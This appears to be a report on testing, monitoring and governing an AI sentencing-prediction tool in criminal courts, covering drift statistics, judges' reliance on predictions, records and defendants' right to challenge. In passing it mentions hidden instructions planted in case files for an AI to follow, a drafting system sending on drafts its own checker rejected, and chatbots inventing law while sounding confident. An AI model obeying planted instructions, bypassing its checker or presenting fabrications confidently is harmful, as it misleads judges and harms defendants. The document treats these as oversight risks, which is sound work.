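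Suppose that VERDICT would match judges' independent decisions on the charge in 860 of 1,000 cases, but in only 800 after a change in court practice. If judges see the predictions and adopt 60 of the 200 they would otherwise have disagreed with, measured agreement would still be 86%, so the court's statistics would not show the decline.

The memory would then store those 60 cases as confirmed precedents. A language model could turn them into micro-directives, which would make the tool more likely to give the same answers again. Ordinary retraining on recent judgments causes the same problem more slowly. A later vendor might not know that a tool had influenced the judgments in its training data.

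The court can reduce the problem by hiding the prediction from the judge in a random selection of cases and using only those cases to measure agreement and update the tool. The selection has to be random because judges might otherwise look at predictions mainly in difficult cases, leaving mostly easy ones for the measurement. Even with the prediction hidden, the judge's decision is not perfectly independent of the tool, since a judge who has seen hundreds of its predictions may have started to decide cases in similar ways.

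### A monitoring plan

The number of cases a court needs depends on how small a decline it wants to detect. VERDICT's agreement on charges in the 2025 cases was about 86%. A fall to 80% would mean 60 more mismatches in every 1,000 cases. The standard formula for comparing two periods gives the number of cases needed in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.86 × 0.14 + 0.80 × 0.20) / (0.86 − 0.80)² ≈ 610

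The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the court an 80% chance of detecting the decline if it is real. A court with 6,100 suitable cases a year could therefore hide the predictions in one case in ten and make one comparison a year.

Smaller declines take far more cases to detect. For a fall from 86% to 83%, the court would need about 2,280 cases in each period. A large first sample reduces the number needed later. With 5,000 cases in the first period, about 370 in the second would be enough to detect a fall from 86% to 80%. The court should draw the first sample from its own files rather than rely on a vendor's published score.

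The court could organise its checks like this.

| When | What to check | Reason for a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | The share of each charge, the wording and length of the facts, and any article the tool has not seen before | A sudden change, even before the courts have decided the cases |
| Every quarter | Whether predicted prison terms are too long or too short | Errors that increasingly go in one direction |
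| After every 610 hidden cases | Agreement on the charge, recalculated with the original mix of cases | A statistically significant fall |
| Before any change in the law takes effect | New test cases written by lawyers | Any wrong answer that follows from the old law |
| Before every update of the tool | The old and new versions on the same recent cases | Answers that were right and become wrong |

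The quarterly check can reveal a change in sentencing from relatively few cases. If wrong predictions used to be split evenly between terms that were too long and too short, about 40 out of 80 should be too long. If 55 are too long, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the court should ask whether its judges have become more lenient.

Testing each charge separately will produce false alarms. If the court tests 20 charges every quarter at the 5% level, it runs 80 tests a year and can expect about four alarms even if nothing changes. After an alarm, it should test a fresh sample of the same charge before concluding that the tool's performance has declined.

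Statistical monitoring is almost useless for rare offences. An offence with 40 cases a year would take about 15 years to produce the 610 cases needed for the second period, even if judges decided all of them without seeing a prediction. Comparing one year's 40 cases with the next year's would reliably detect only a large fall, from 86% to about 59% or lower.

A change in the law should therefore trigger a review of how the tool handles the affected offence, however few cases there are. Lawyers can write test cases before the change takes effect, including some close to each new threshold and some about events that the old law still governs. If the tool gets one in ten such cases wrong, 29 independent test cases would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one error. A single error could be enough reason to stop using the tool for that offence until the vendor fixes the cause, though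 passing all 29 would not show that the tool is safe for that offence.

A new ruling from the highest court should trigger the same review. Gradual changes in how judges treat a rare offence are harder to catch because they don't happen on a particular date. For rare offences, a lawyer could read every case each year where the prediction didn't match the judgment. With 40 cases and 86% agreement, that would be about six cases.

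## Testing whether judges catch the system's errors

The tests so far measure the tool, but the judge decides the case. A very accurate tool could make decisions worse if judges stopped working through cases themselves. Decisions could also improve with a mediocre tool if it mostly alerted judges to things they had missed. A court therefore needs to compare the decisions of judges who have the tool with those of judges who don't. A shadow trial can't provide this comparison because it runs the tool on live cases without showing its output to the judges deciding them.

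### Errors corrected and errors caused

Suppose a judge chooses a charge, sees the tool's prediction and then makes a final decision.

| Judge alone | After seeing the prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No change |
| Right | Wrong | The tool caused an error |
| Wrong | Right | The tool corrected an error |
| Wrong | Wrong | The error remains |

The tool's net benefit is the number of errors it corrects minus the number it causes. If judges alone would choose the wrong charge in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the tool corrects 30 of those errors but causes 25 new ones, 45 errors remain. That is five fewer than without the tool, but 25 defendants face the wrong charge because of it.

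The rate at which judges agree with the tool doesn't measure how often they catch its errors or how often it changes their decisions. A judge who agrees with 90% of the predictions might have made nearly all the same decisions without them.

### What judges do with risk scores

Most of the evidence about judges and algorithmic advice concerns risk scores such as COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare this research to drug testing. Showing that a score predicts rearrest is like an early safety trial, and measuring its effect on judges' decisions is like the large final trial. They found few good studies of the effect on judges' decisions, and nearly all were American.

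The best test of whether judges catch a system's errors is the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70% of the time. Their false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without the assessment. The scores may have changed few decisions, or they may have prevented about as many errors as they caused.

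The analysis also found that the recommendations alone would have been wrong more often than the judges alone. Judges who saw the scores did no worse than those who did not, so they apparently did not follow the bad advice often enough to do measurable harm.

Other studies found small effects. In a laboratory experiment by Grgić-Hlača and others, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen, people predicted more accurately with advice but still did worse than the algorithm. Stevenson and Doleac studied a sentencing tool in Virginia and found that its influence on judges shrank over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges rely too heavily on these tools.

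A court should look at results for individual judges as well as the average, because an average can hide large differences between them. Angelova and others studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges whose overrides made decisions worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct.

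### How a predicted sentence differs

A risk score informs one part of a judge's decision, while a predicted sentence proposes the decision itself, which makes it closer to a prosecutor's recommendation. A 1975 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found that judges setting bail appeared to rely almost entirely on such recommendations, though they had claimed to consider many factors. Judges may follow software less because it lacks a prosecutor's authority, but the study is a reason not to assume that they would treat a predicted sentence as cautiously as a risk score.

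A predicted sentence is also a number, and people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found anchoring in judges and jurors. One of these, *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, found that even irrelevant numbers influenced legal experts' sentencing decisions. Bushway and others studied mistakes in calculating guideline sentences in real cases and found evidence consistent with anchoring.

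The review does not report how large these effects were, but a court can measure anchoring in its own judges. Two groups of judges could receive the same closed theft file, one with a predicted term of six months and the other with ten. If the first group's sentences averaged 7.0 months and the second's 8.6, the calculation would be:

(8.6 − 7.0) / (10 − 6) = 0.4

The sentence would then shift by about 40% of the error in the prediction, so a prediction five months too long would add about two months. This matters for a tool like VERDICT, whose predicted prison-term band differs from the court's in more than half of cases.

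Both groups of judges in this test have the same file, and the court assigns the two predictions at random, so the difference between the groups' sentences shows how much the prediction alone influenced them. Some influence may be reasonable, because a prediction, unlike a dice roll, contains information about past cases.

The results for risk scores may carry over better to a predicted charge. Choosing a charge is legal work that judges know well, and they may be more willing to reject bad advice about it than about a defendant's future behaviour. But risk scores do not usually come with several paragraphs of fluent legal argument, so studies of them cannot show how judges would respond to such an argument.

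### Trials of language-model advice

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model advice with 66 law students. A court gives a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. In debt cases, staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles must check that the claim meets a list of requirements. For example, the creditor must have sued within four years of the last payment.

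The students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each. Half of the reviews came from students who also saw the assistant's recommendation on each requirement, with a short explanation and quotations from the filings. Students with the assistant were right on about 94% of requirements, compared with about 88% for those without it, and they took about a quarter less time.

Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But the assistant alone was right on about 93% of requirements, only about a percentage point less often than the students who used it. Across roughly 1,430 decisions, the assistant was wrong about 104 times and the students about 90 times. If the students corrected more than half of the 104 mistakes, fewer than 52 remained, so roughly 40 or more of their 90 errors must have come from rejecting correct advice. A court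 that counts only the errors reviewers catch would miss the errors they introduce this way.

The study is encouraging, but a criminal court should apply it cautiously. The requirements mostly concerned facts that a reader can find in the documents, whereas choosing a charge or a sentence takes more judgment. The website also marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied when the time ran out, which may have lowered the score of the slower, unassisted group. Only 11 of the reviews in each group involved a defect serious enough to prevent judgment. Unassisted students rejected the claim in eight of these reviews and assisted students in nine, too small a difference to show that the assistant helped with the most serious errors.

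In a much larger trial, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani statutes and judgments, and training on how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The control group got only the general course.

Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases, an estimated 1,848 more a year (6.3%) at the median share of such judges. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases hardly changed. A language model also compared judgments that each judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and specific training, compared with 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of these comparisons, and their pooled assessment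 agreed with the model's 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

None of these measures shows how many errors judges caught. A party may accept a wrong judgment because an appeal costs too much or because nobody noticed the error. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet examine how often higher courts reversed the decisions, because appeals take years. The judges also used JudgeGPT mainly for legal research and drafting, so the trial did not test predicted outcomes.

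The trial suggests that training affects how judges use such a tool. Judges with specific training shifted from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify, to tasks such as improving a text. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that training also lowered the share of requests in which judges inappropriately delegated work to the chatbot. But judges who delegate less may still miss errors in the answers they request.

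### Errors that reached students and judges

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) found that chatbots often sounded no less sure when they were wrong, so readers can't rely on a chatbot's confidence to spot its mistakes. Three chatbots each answered 60 problems in Indian contract law, giving a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Ten of the problems concerned specific relief, including a 2018 amendment that made courts more likely to order a party to perform a contract.

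| Chatbot | Right, all 60 problems | Right, the ten including the 2018 amendment | Wrong answers with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 | 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 6 | 9 of 14 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 5 | 19 of 19 |

In one problem, a buyer hired someone else to complete a contract after the seller broke it, and sued the seller for the cost. The amended law requires at least 30 days' written notice first, but Perplexity's answer gave a made-up seven-day period. The prompt may have made the chatbots sound more confident, because it gave them the role of senior judges and required a definite verdict. Ten problems are also too few to show which chatbot handles amendments best.

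John and colleagues then surveyed 380 Indian law students, 52.6% of whom said they checked AI output only sometimes. Students who had seen invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one.

The researchers suggest that encountering false citations makes students more careful. But students who check every citation will also find more false ones, and those who never check may believe there were none, so the survey cannot show which explanation is right. It also cannot show whether students would have noticed the mistakes in the 60 problems, because nobody asked them to review the chatbots' answers.

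In 2025 two American federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, also let such errors into their rulings. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*, Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft an opinion, and an intern working for Neals had used ChatGPT for legal research. The errors Wu describes included citations to nonexistent cases, false quotations and false accounts of what the plaintiffs had alleged. Both judges signed the rulings, as The Washington Times (2025) reports, and withdrew them after litigants pointed out the errors.

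The R Street Institute attributes these failures to automation bias, which may explain the mistakes by the clerk and the intern. But according to TribLive, both judges said the rulings had skipped their chambers' usual review. The two cases therefore show how easily a draft can bypass review, but little about how many errors a careful reviewer would miss. FedScoop reports that Neals also said the intern had broken chambers policy, so the policy alone did not prevent the error.

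Particle News' *Judges Acknowledge AI Driven Errors in Court Orders After Grassley Inquiry* reports that Wingate now requires a second, independent review and printed copies of the cited cases. The printing requirement should expose an invented case, because there would be nothing to print, but it would not show that a predicted sentence is two months too long. The parties' lawyers would also find that error much harder to prove than a false citation.

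### Whether written reasons help reviewers

Written reasons could help a judge find a mistake by showing where an argument fails, but they could also make a wrong prediction more persuasive. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible. Worledge and colleagues cite three studies in which explanations made people more likely to rely on incorrect recommendations, including one of clinicians choosing antidepressants.

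Worledge and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when an explanation lets them check the advice. Nielsen and others ran an experiment with 206 law students and found that highlighting passages in legal complaints reduced the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

The Los Angeles assistant was designed to be checked. It selects quotations from the filings before it writes its explanation, and a program discards any quotation it cannot find in the original. In one example, the assistant gives the date of the debtor's last payment as 4 December 2022 and links to the page of the complaint that contains the date, so a reviewer can confirm it in seconds. A similar requirement in the drainage case would have left the trace with no passage to cite for the voluntary surrender, which appeared nowhere in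 the facts.

This safeguard works less well for questions of judgment. In the barbecue case, a tool could accurately quote a witness who described the man's anger and omit another who described an old grudge. A judge who opened the link would find a real quotation and might not look for the second witness. The students in Los Angeles saw explanations and quotations together, so their results do not show how much the quotations alone helped.

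A court could test whether reviewers catch the system's errors by giving them the same closed cases in three versions: the prediction alone, the prediction with reasons, and the prediction with reasons linked to the file. Some of the predictions should be wrong. If reviewers accept 30% of the wrong predictions when they see no reasons and 45% when they do, the reasons are making them worse at catching errors, even if they say they find the reasons useful.

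### How many errors would remain

VERDICT's predicted charge differed from the court's in about 142 of 1,000 cases. Suppose all 142 predictions are wrong and the other 858 are right. If judges catch 70% of the wrong predictions, they correct about 99 and adopt the other 43.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how often judges would err alone. If they would choose the wrong charge in 6% of cases, the tool reduces errors from 60 to 43, but if they would do so in 3%, it increases them from 30 to 43. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments made without AI and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether. Court staff there spend about four minutes on a case, so the error rate may differ in a criminal court, which should measure its own.

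The count of 43 errors also leaves out correct predictions that judges reject. If judges wrongly replaced 1% of the 858 correct charges, they would add about nine errors, for a total of about 52. To match judges who make only 30 errors without the system, judges using it would then have to catch about 85% of its wrong predictions.

A more accurate tool might not solve the problem. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes over-reliance on automated systems to how people allocate attention. A judge who rarely sees a wrong prediction may stop looking for one. If a better tool were wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases but judges caught only 20% of its mistakes, 40 errors would remain, compared with 43 for the less accurate tool.

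### Ways to organise the review

| Method | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The judge records a provisional view first | The judge forms a view before seeing the prediction | It saves little time |
| Reviewers receive files with planted errors | The court learns what share they catch | Reviewers may be more alert than usual |
| The court guarantees time for each case | Reviewers have a chance to read the file | They may not use the time for checking |
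| The tool shows the strongest contrary argument | Reviewers see another possible answer | A weak argument may make the prediction more convincing |

For charges and sentences, the best default is for judges to record a provisional view before they see the prediction. This protects their first view from anchoring, and it lets the court track how often predictions change judges' minds and in which direction. If the court wants changes explained, it should ask judges why they moved towards the prediction, since the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice advises that judges need not justify departing from a prediction.

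A judge who knows that a prediction is coming may put less effort into the provisional view. That view may therefore be worse than the decision the judge would have made without the tool, so the court still needs a comparison group.

Planting errors in case files is the most direct way to measure how many mistakes judges catch. The court should use closed cases, because a missed error in a live one could harm a defendant. Wrong predictions should be about as common as they are in practice, or judges will become unusually suspicious. At a rate of 142 wrong predictions per 1,000, a test needs about 700 files to include 100 of them. If judges caught 70 of the 100, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way.

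Guaranteed review time matters most if the court adopted the tool to save time. In the Los Angeles study, students had up to ten minutes per case, two and a half times what court staff spend on average. If the court assigns more cases because reviews are faster, reviewers may no longer have time to check the tool's output. The study did not compare different time limits, so it does not show how much time is enough.

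The case for showing the judge a contrary argument is reasonable but less certain. In the barbecue case, the argument might draw the judge's attention to evidence of a personal grudge. But in the *CourtReasoner* tests, GPT-4o's research mode argued worse for the side that had lost in court, so a tool may produce a poor argument where the judge needs a good one. In a criminal case, the defence lawyer, who has access to the file and the defendant, could write the argument instead. A court should first test whether either version helps reviewers reject more wrong predictions without making them reject more correct ones.

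After these tests, the court could randomly assign some judges to use the tool and others to work without it. Experienced lawyers should then assess whether each charge was right, without knowing which judges had the tool. For sentences within the legal range, the court could instead give judges in both groups the same closed files and compare how widely their sentences vary. A narrower spread would show more consistency, but not necessarily fairer sentences.

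A trial is more realistic if it gives some judges predictions in all their cases than if it gives every judge predictions in some cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges as more responsive to recommendations when more of their cases include one. If that is right, a trial that shows each judge predictions in only half of their cases could underestimate how much the tool would influence them if it covered every case.

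Such a trial would need about 3,260 cases in each group to detect a rise in wrong charges from 30 to 43 per 1,000, using the same formula as for measuring decline over time. It would need more if some judges make many more mistakes than others, because cases decided by the same judge are not independent. A small court could run a trial jointly with other courts, or it could rely on planted errors and not let judges use the tool until they have decided.

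## Setting up records, disclosure, challenge and suspension

Even a tool that passes every test will be wrong in some cases, and a defendant sentenced in one of those cases needs a way to find out and object. The court has to set this up before any judge sees a prediction, because if the software doesn't save a record at the time, nobody can reconstruct it later.

### Testing before judges see anything

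A court can start by testing AI on closed cases, where a wrong answer harms nobody. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes a sandbox for American courts, a secure system run by the judiciary. Judges and staff would give the same task to models from several companies and compare the answers with known outcomes. The contracts would bar the companies from keeping what judges type or training models on it. Otherwise, an AI company that was a party to a case could study the judge's earlier questions and adjust its arguments.

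One of Ho and Martin's demonstrations shows why judges should look at how a tool worked as well as what it wrote. They asked Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to analyse public comments on the repeal of some environmental regulations. In 18 minutes it found a docket of 88,800 comments, processed more than 500,000 words of them and wrote a memo with citations. When they inspected its steps, they saw that it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search, which a judge could not have learned from the memo alone.

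Judges and court staff in the United States already have a simpler sandbox, which the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) opened in January 2025 (*AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff*, 2025). Its chatbot is built on ChatGPT, and NCSC promises that users' data stays in a protected cloud unless they choose to leave it for a commercial product (*AI sandbox*).

A sandbox is good for learning how a tool fails, but it does not measure the error rate, because users try whatever interests them. The court needs a shadow trial on live cases to measure it. A clerk who works for none of the judges deciding those cases saves each indictment when it arrives, runs the tool on it and seals the prediction. After the judgment, lawyers compare it with the prediction. If the predicted charge matches the judgment in 86% of 400 cases, the true rate for similar cases is probably between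 83% and 89%. The court should write down the result it requires before anyone opens the predictions, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the tool achieved.

The court should also test the version of the tool its judges would use. Ho and Martin recall that Uber identified police regulators and showed them a simulated version of its app, with cars that never arrived. They want contracts that limit a supplier's ability to treat judicial users differently.

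Sealing predictions creates an ethical problem because it can delay the discovery of an error. Suppose the tool predicts a sentence of eight months, the judge imposes four years, and the difference is due to a previous conviction that belongs to another man with the same name. If the lawyers compare predictions with judgments only once a year, the defendant may have lost his right to appeal by the time they notice. They should therefore review large differences after each judgment, while an appeal is still possible, and tell both parties if they find a legal error.

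### Starting with named offences

If the shadow trial succeeds, the court can approve the tool for a narrow use, for example thefts committed by a single adult defendant after the latest amendment to Article 264. The approval could also require that the judge see the prediction only after entering a provisional term. For the most advanced uses of generative AI, CEPEJ recommends a positive evaluation of the earlier phases, separate approval for each step and a defined way to reverse that step.

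A court's contract for an AI tool should allow only the uses that have been approved. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) describes a pilot in which six Los Angeles judges and their research attorneys are testing Learned Hand, a tool that drafts orders and research memos. They use it mainly in civil cases, but the court's contract, worth roughly $314,000, also allows its use for criminal motions to exclude evidence or to reconsider a conviction. The judge who chairs the Judicial Technology Advisory Committee said she learned only recently that the tool might be used beyond civil cases. Officials would not describe in detail how they will decide whether to allow that.

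### What to record in each case

| Part of the record | What it contains | What someone can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input facts | The full text the tool received, who wrote it, when, and from which documents | Whether a disputed fact went in as a settled one |
| Software | The exact version of every model, the prompts, the settings and any stored earlier cases | Whether a later rerun uses the same system |
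| Law | The text of each provision, the dates it was in force and the date of the conduct | Whether the tool applied the right version |
| Search | Every query, the authorities it returned and those the tool discarded | Whether the tool missed an authority or stopped searching early |
| Drafts | Every draft, rejection and correction, and whether the tool reached its limit on rounds | Whether the checker approved the final draft |
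| Display | What appeared on the judge's screen, and when | What could have influenced the judge |
| Judge | The provisional term, the final term and the reason for any move towards the prediction | Whether the sentence changed after the judge saw the prediction |

The software should automatically save everything except the judge's reason for departing from the prediction. The form should include a space for that reason, which the judge can leave blank. A sentence such as "the tool counted a drug-treatment order as a conviction" would help the next judge and the supplier.

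It matters who wrote the input facts because an indictment is one side's account. If the prosecutor wrote that the defendant "broke in" but the defence says the door was open, the tool may treat the break-in as proven. The record should keep the original file as well as its visible text, because CEPEJ warns that parties may hide instructions to an AI system in invisible or microscopic text.

The entry on rounds is easy to overlook, but a system like VERDICT can send on a draft that its own supervisor model rejected.

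The record needs to include a copy of the screen because how a prediction is displayed can change its effect. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that interface design is critical to how judges engage with what a language model writes. A predicted term shown in large red type above the file is likely to influence a judge more than the same number behind a button.

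### When a case cannot be replayed

A counterfactual test can show which facts a prediction depended on, which even a complete record does not show. The test works only if the tool has not changed since it made the prediction.

Suppose that in March the tool predicts a sentence of eight months for a theft, and the defendant appeals in November. By then, the supplier has replaced the model, and a rerun gives six months. The results may differ because the March prediction contained an error or only because the model changed. Even if the rerun gave eight months again, it would not show which facts the old model had relied on, because the new model could reach the same number from different ones. The supplier may also change a model without the court noticing. Learned Hand, for example, combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so an update by any of the three companies could change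 its answers.

The court's most reliable solution is to keep its own copy of the model. A model with 7 billion parameters, the size of VERDICT's drafter, takes up about 14 gigabytes in a common format. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own language model for sentencing, which has cost more than $7 million, according to Ho and Martin. They doubt that American courts have the technical capacity to do the same. A court that runs its own system would have to rely on smaller, openly available models.

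If the model stays on the supplier's computers, the contract should require the supplier to keep each version available until every appeal that depends on it has ended. As a fallback, the software can run each case several times on the first day, including once with each disputed fact changed, and save the results. The defence could then at least see whether the alleged break-in affected the predicted term, even if the model is no longer available.

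Banning the supplier from retaining data protects the parties and the judge, but it also makes it more urgent for the court to keep its own record. If the court loses that record, the supplier will have no copy.

### *Loomis* and trade secrets

The best-known ruling on a defendant's right to challenge such software is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It concerned COMPAS, which produces a risk score rather than a predicted judgment, but the defendant similarly could not examine how the software reached its result.

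Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS risk assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis's sentences totaled six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

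Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the way the tool weighs its factors as a trade secret, so Loomis could not check whether his score was accurate. He also objected that the score described groups rather than him and took his gender into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. It pointed out that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers, such as the number of times police had arrested him (12). He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other information made the score inaccurate.

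This only partly answers his objection. If the 12 should have been 2, Loomis could have said so. But if the formula gave arrests too much weight, the score could be wrong even if every answer was correct, and he had no way to show it. Because the formula was secret, the parties could not even agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court did not establish which of them was right, but held that using gender made the score more accurate.

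Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and received few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Judges may consider a score when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but it cannot be the determining factor, and they must explain what else independently supports the sentence. Each report must also include a warning to the judge that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies raise concerns about minority offenders, that nobody has validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing. The Wisconsin State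 Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer himself has said it was not developed for sentencing.

These limits would restrict the use of a predicted sentence much more than that of a risk score. A predicted prison term is a proposal about how severe the sentence should be, so a court that applied the same rule to it could hardly show it to a judge before the decision.

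The weakest part of the ruling is its finding that the score made no difference. At sentencing, the judge listed the risk assessment among his reasons. At a later hearing, he said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, since Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence without the score. But the judge was reconstructing his reasoning after a challenge, and nobody had recorded what sentence he had in mind before he saw the score. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Without a record of the judge's provisional view, an appeal court would struggle to tell which he had done.

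Freeman argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) that the court failed to protect due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

Some later decisions have given people more access. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a man on probation was entitled to see the complete risk assessment behind his conditions, which is roughly what Loomis already had. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court went further and required the prosecution to give defence experts the source code of DNA-matching software under a protective order. The software had produced evidence for a trial, where the rules are stricter than at sentencing, but the case shows that a court can protect a trade secret without keeping it from the defence.

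The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case on automated credit scoring. It held that the person affected is entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure actually applied, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much to disclose. The ruling does not govern criminal sentencing, but criminal courts could borrow this disclosure procedure.

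### When the parties do not know

Loomis at least knew that the judge had his score, whereas parties in the Californian pilot may never learn that a judge or research attorney used the AI assistant. According to CalMatters, the policies of the Los Angeles and Riverside courts require disclosure only when generative AI wrote an entire document. A judge who rewrote one paragraph of an AI-drafted ruling would apparently not have to mention the tool.

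Both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs know about tests on their cases. The Los Angeles court said it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided. If so, the parties have less to object to. But the contract allows tests on live cases, and the court's executive officer said judges and attorneys use the tool to help draft tentative rulings. A losing party has no easy way to find out whether the tool was used in their case.

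Some judges worry most about a use that is close to outcome prediction. Two senior judges told colleagues that the tool could help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. One judge who heard them understood that it could generate tentative decisions on whether a petition should go forward, and feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". The court says it has no plans to use the tool this way, although the contract permits it. Many petitioners are in prison and do not yet have a lawyer, so they are unlikely to ask whether software assessed their case first.

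Under CEPEJ's higher standard, parties have the right to know which elements of a decision generative AI helped produce, and should have equal access to its output. When AI predicts a sentence, the parties need this information before the judge makes the sentence final. If they learn of it only in the judgment, their first chance to correct a mistake is on appeal.

### What the defence needs

A defence lawyer can do nothing with a notice that "AI assisted the court". To test a predicted eight-month sentence for theft, the lawyer needs the facts the tool received, the authorities it retrieved, every draft, the final prediction and the error rate for similar thefts. The lawyer may find an invented conviction just by comparing those facts with the case file.

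The lawyer also needs to rerun the tool with different facts. If the indictment lists 8,500 yuan in stolen cash but the shop's receipts show 5,800, the lawyer should be able to enter the lower amount and see whether the predicted prison term changes. The court can provide access on its own computer so that the supplier does not see what the defence enters. The court should also pay for an expert when the defendant cannot, since most defence lawyers have never tested a language model.

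Access to the model's parameters matters less than access to the COMPAS formula would have. With that formula, an expert could have checked how much each arrest added to Loomis's score. A defence lawyer would learn almost nothing from seven billion parameters, but rerunning the tool ten times with different facts might show that its prediction depends on something irrelevant. The lawyer can do this without seeing how the tool works inside, so secrecy is a weak excuse for refusing a useful test.

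### What an appeal court should review

The appeal court should start with the judge's reasons, because they are the legal basis of the sentence and must support it without the prediction. If the judge independently justified the sentence, a bad argument in the tool's trace should not be grounds for overturning it.

But the judge's reasons alone may not show the tool's influence. Suppose a judge in a theft case enters a provisional term of six months, sees a prediction of eight and imposes eight. The judgment cites the amount stolen and the planning involved, and eight months is within the legal range, so nothing looks wrong. The trace, however, shows that the tool counted a previous conviction that did not exist. A reviewer needs both the trace and the provisional term to see that this error may have added two months to the sentence.

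In that situation, the appeal court should send the case to a judge who has not seen the prediction. If the provisional and final terms are the same, the sentence should usually stand. But a prediction can influence a judge without changing the term. A judge who enters a provisional term of eight months and then sees a matching prediction may stop looking for reasons to be lenient, and no record would show it.

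Under Wisconsin law, a defendant who claims that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Hardly any defendants could do that without a record of what the judge saw and when. If the court failed to save that record, it would be fairer to make the state show that the prediction did not affect the sentence.

### Objections from cost, delay and secrecy

The most serious objection is that judges must be able to think in private. Courts traditionally protect judges' drafts and notes, and a judge may write down a provisional term and then abandon it after a second reading. If both parties could see the provisional term, every change of mind would become a ground of appeal, and judges might enter vague or defensive figures.

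The court can deal with most of this by dividing the record. The parties receive everything the tool received and produced, while the judge's provisional term stays sealed. The appeal court opens it only if a party identifies an error in the prediction that could have affected the sentence. This still leaves the judge some exposure, but a judge who finds that unacceptable can opt out of seeing predictions.

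Cost is harder to estimate. Stanford University runs a system that lets nearly 40,000 people compare AI models. Ho and Martin report that it needs one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and contractors, and costs tens of thousands of dollars a month in model fees. That covers a sandbox, but not the lawyers who would read hundreds of cases in a shadow trial. Several small courts could share the costs of both. A court that still cannot afford to check the tool should not use it.

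Giving the parties time to respond will delay sentencing in some cases. Most parties will probably have nothing to add, so a deadline of a few days may be enough. But a defendant in custody who expects a short term could spend those days in jail unnecessarily. In that case, the judge should decide without the prediction.

### Who is responsible

The judge is responsible for the sentence and the reasons, but cannot be expected to know whether a supplier trained its model properly. The court's administration is responsible for checking that, because it chooses the tool, approves its use for each offence, keeps the records and publishes the test results. Judges who hear the relevant cases should sit on the committee that does this work and read the contract before anyone signs it.

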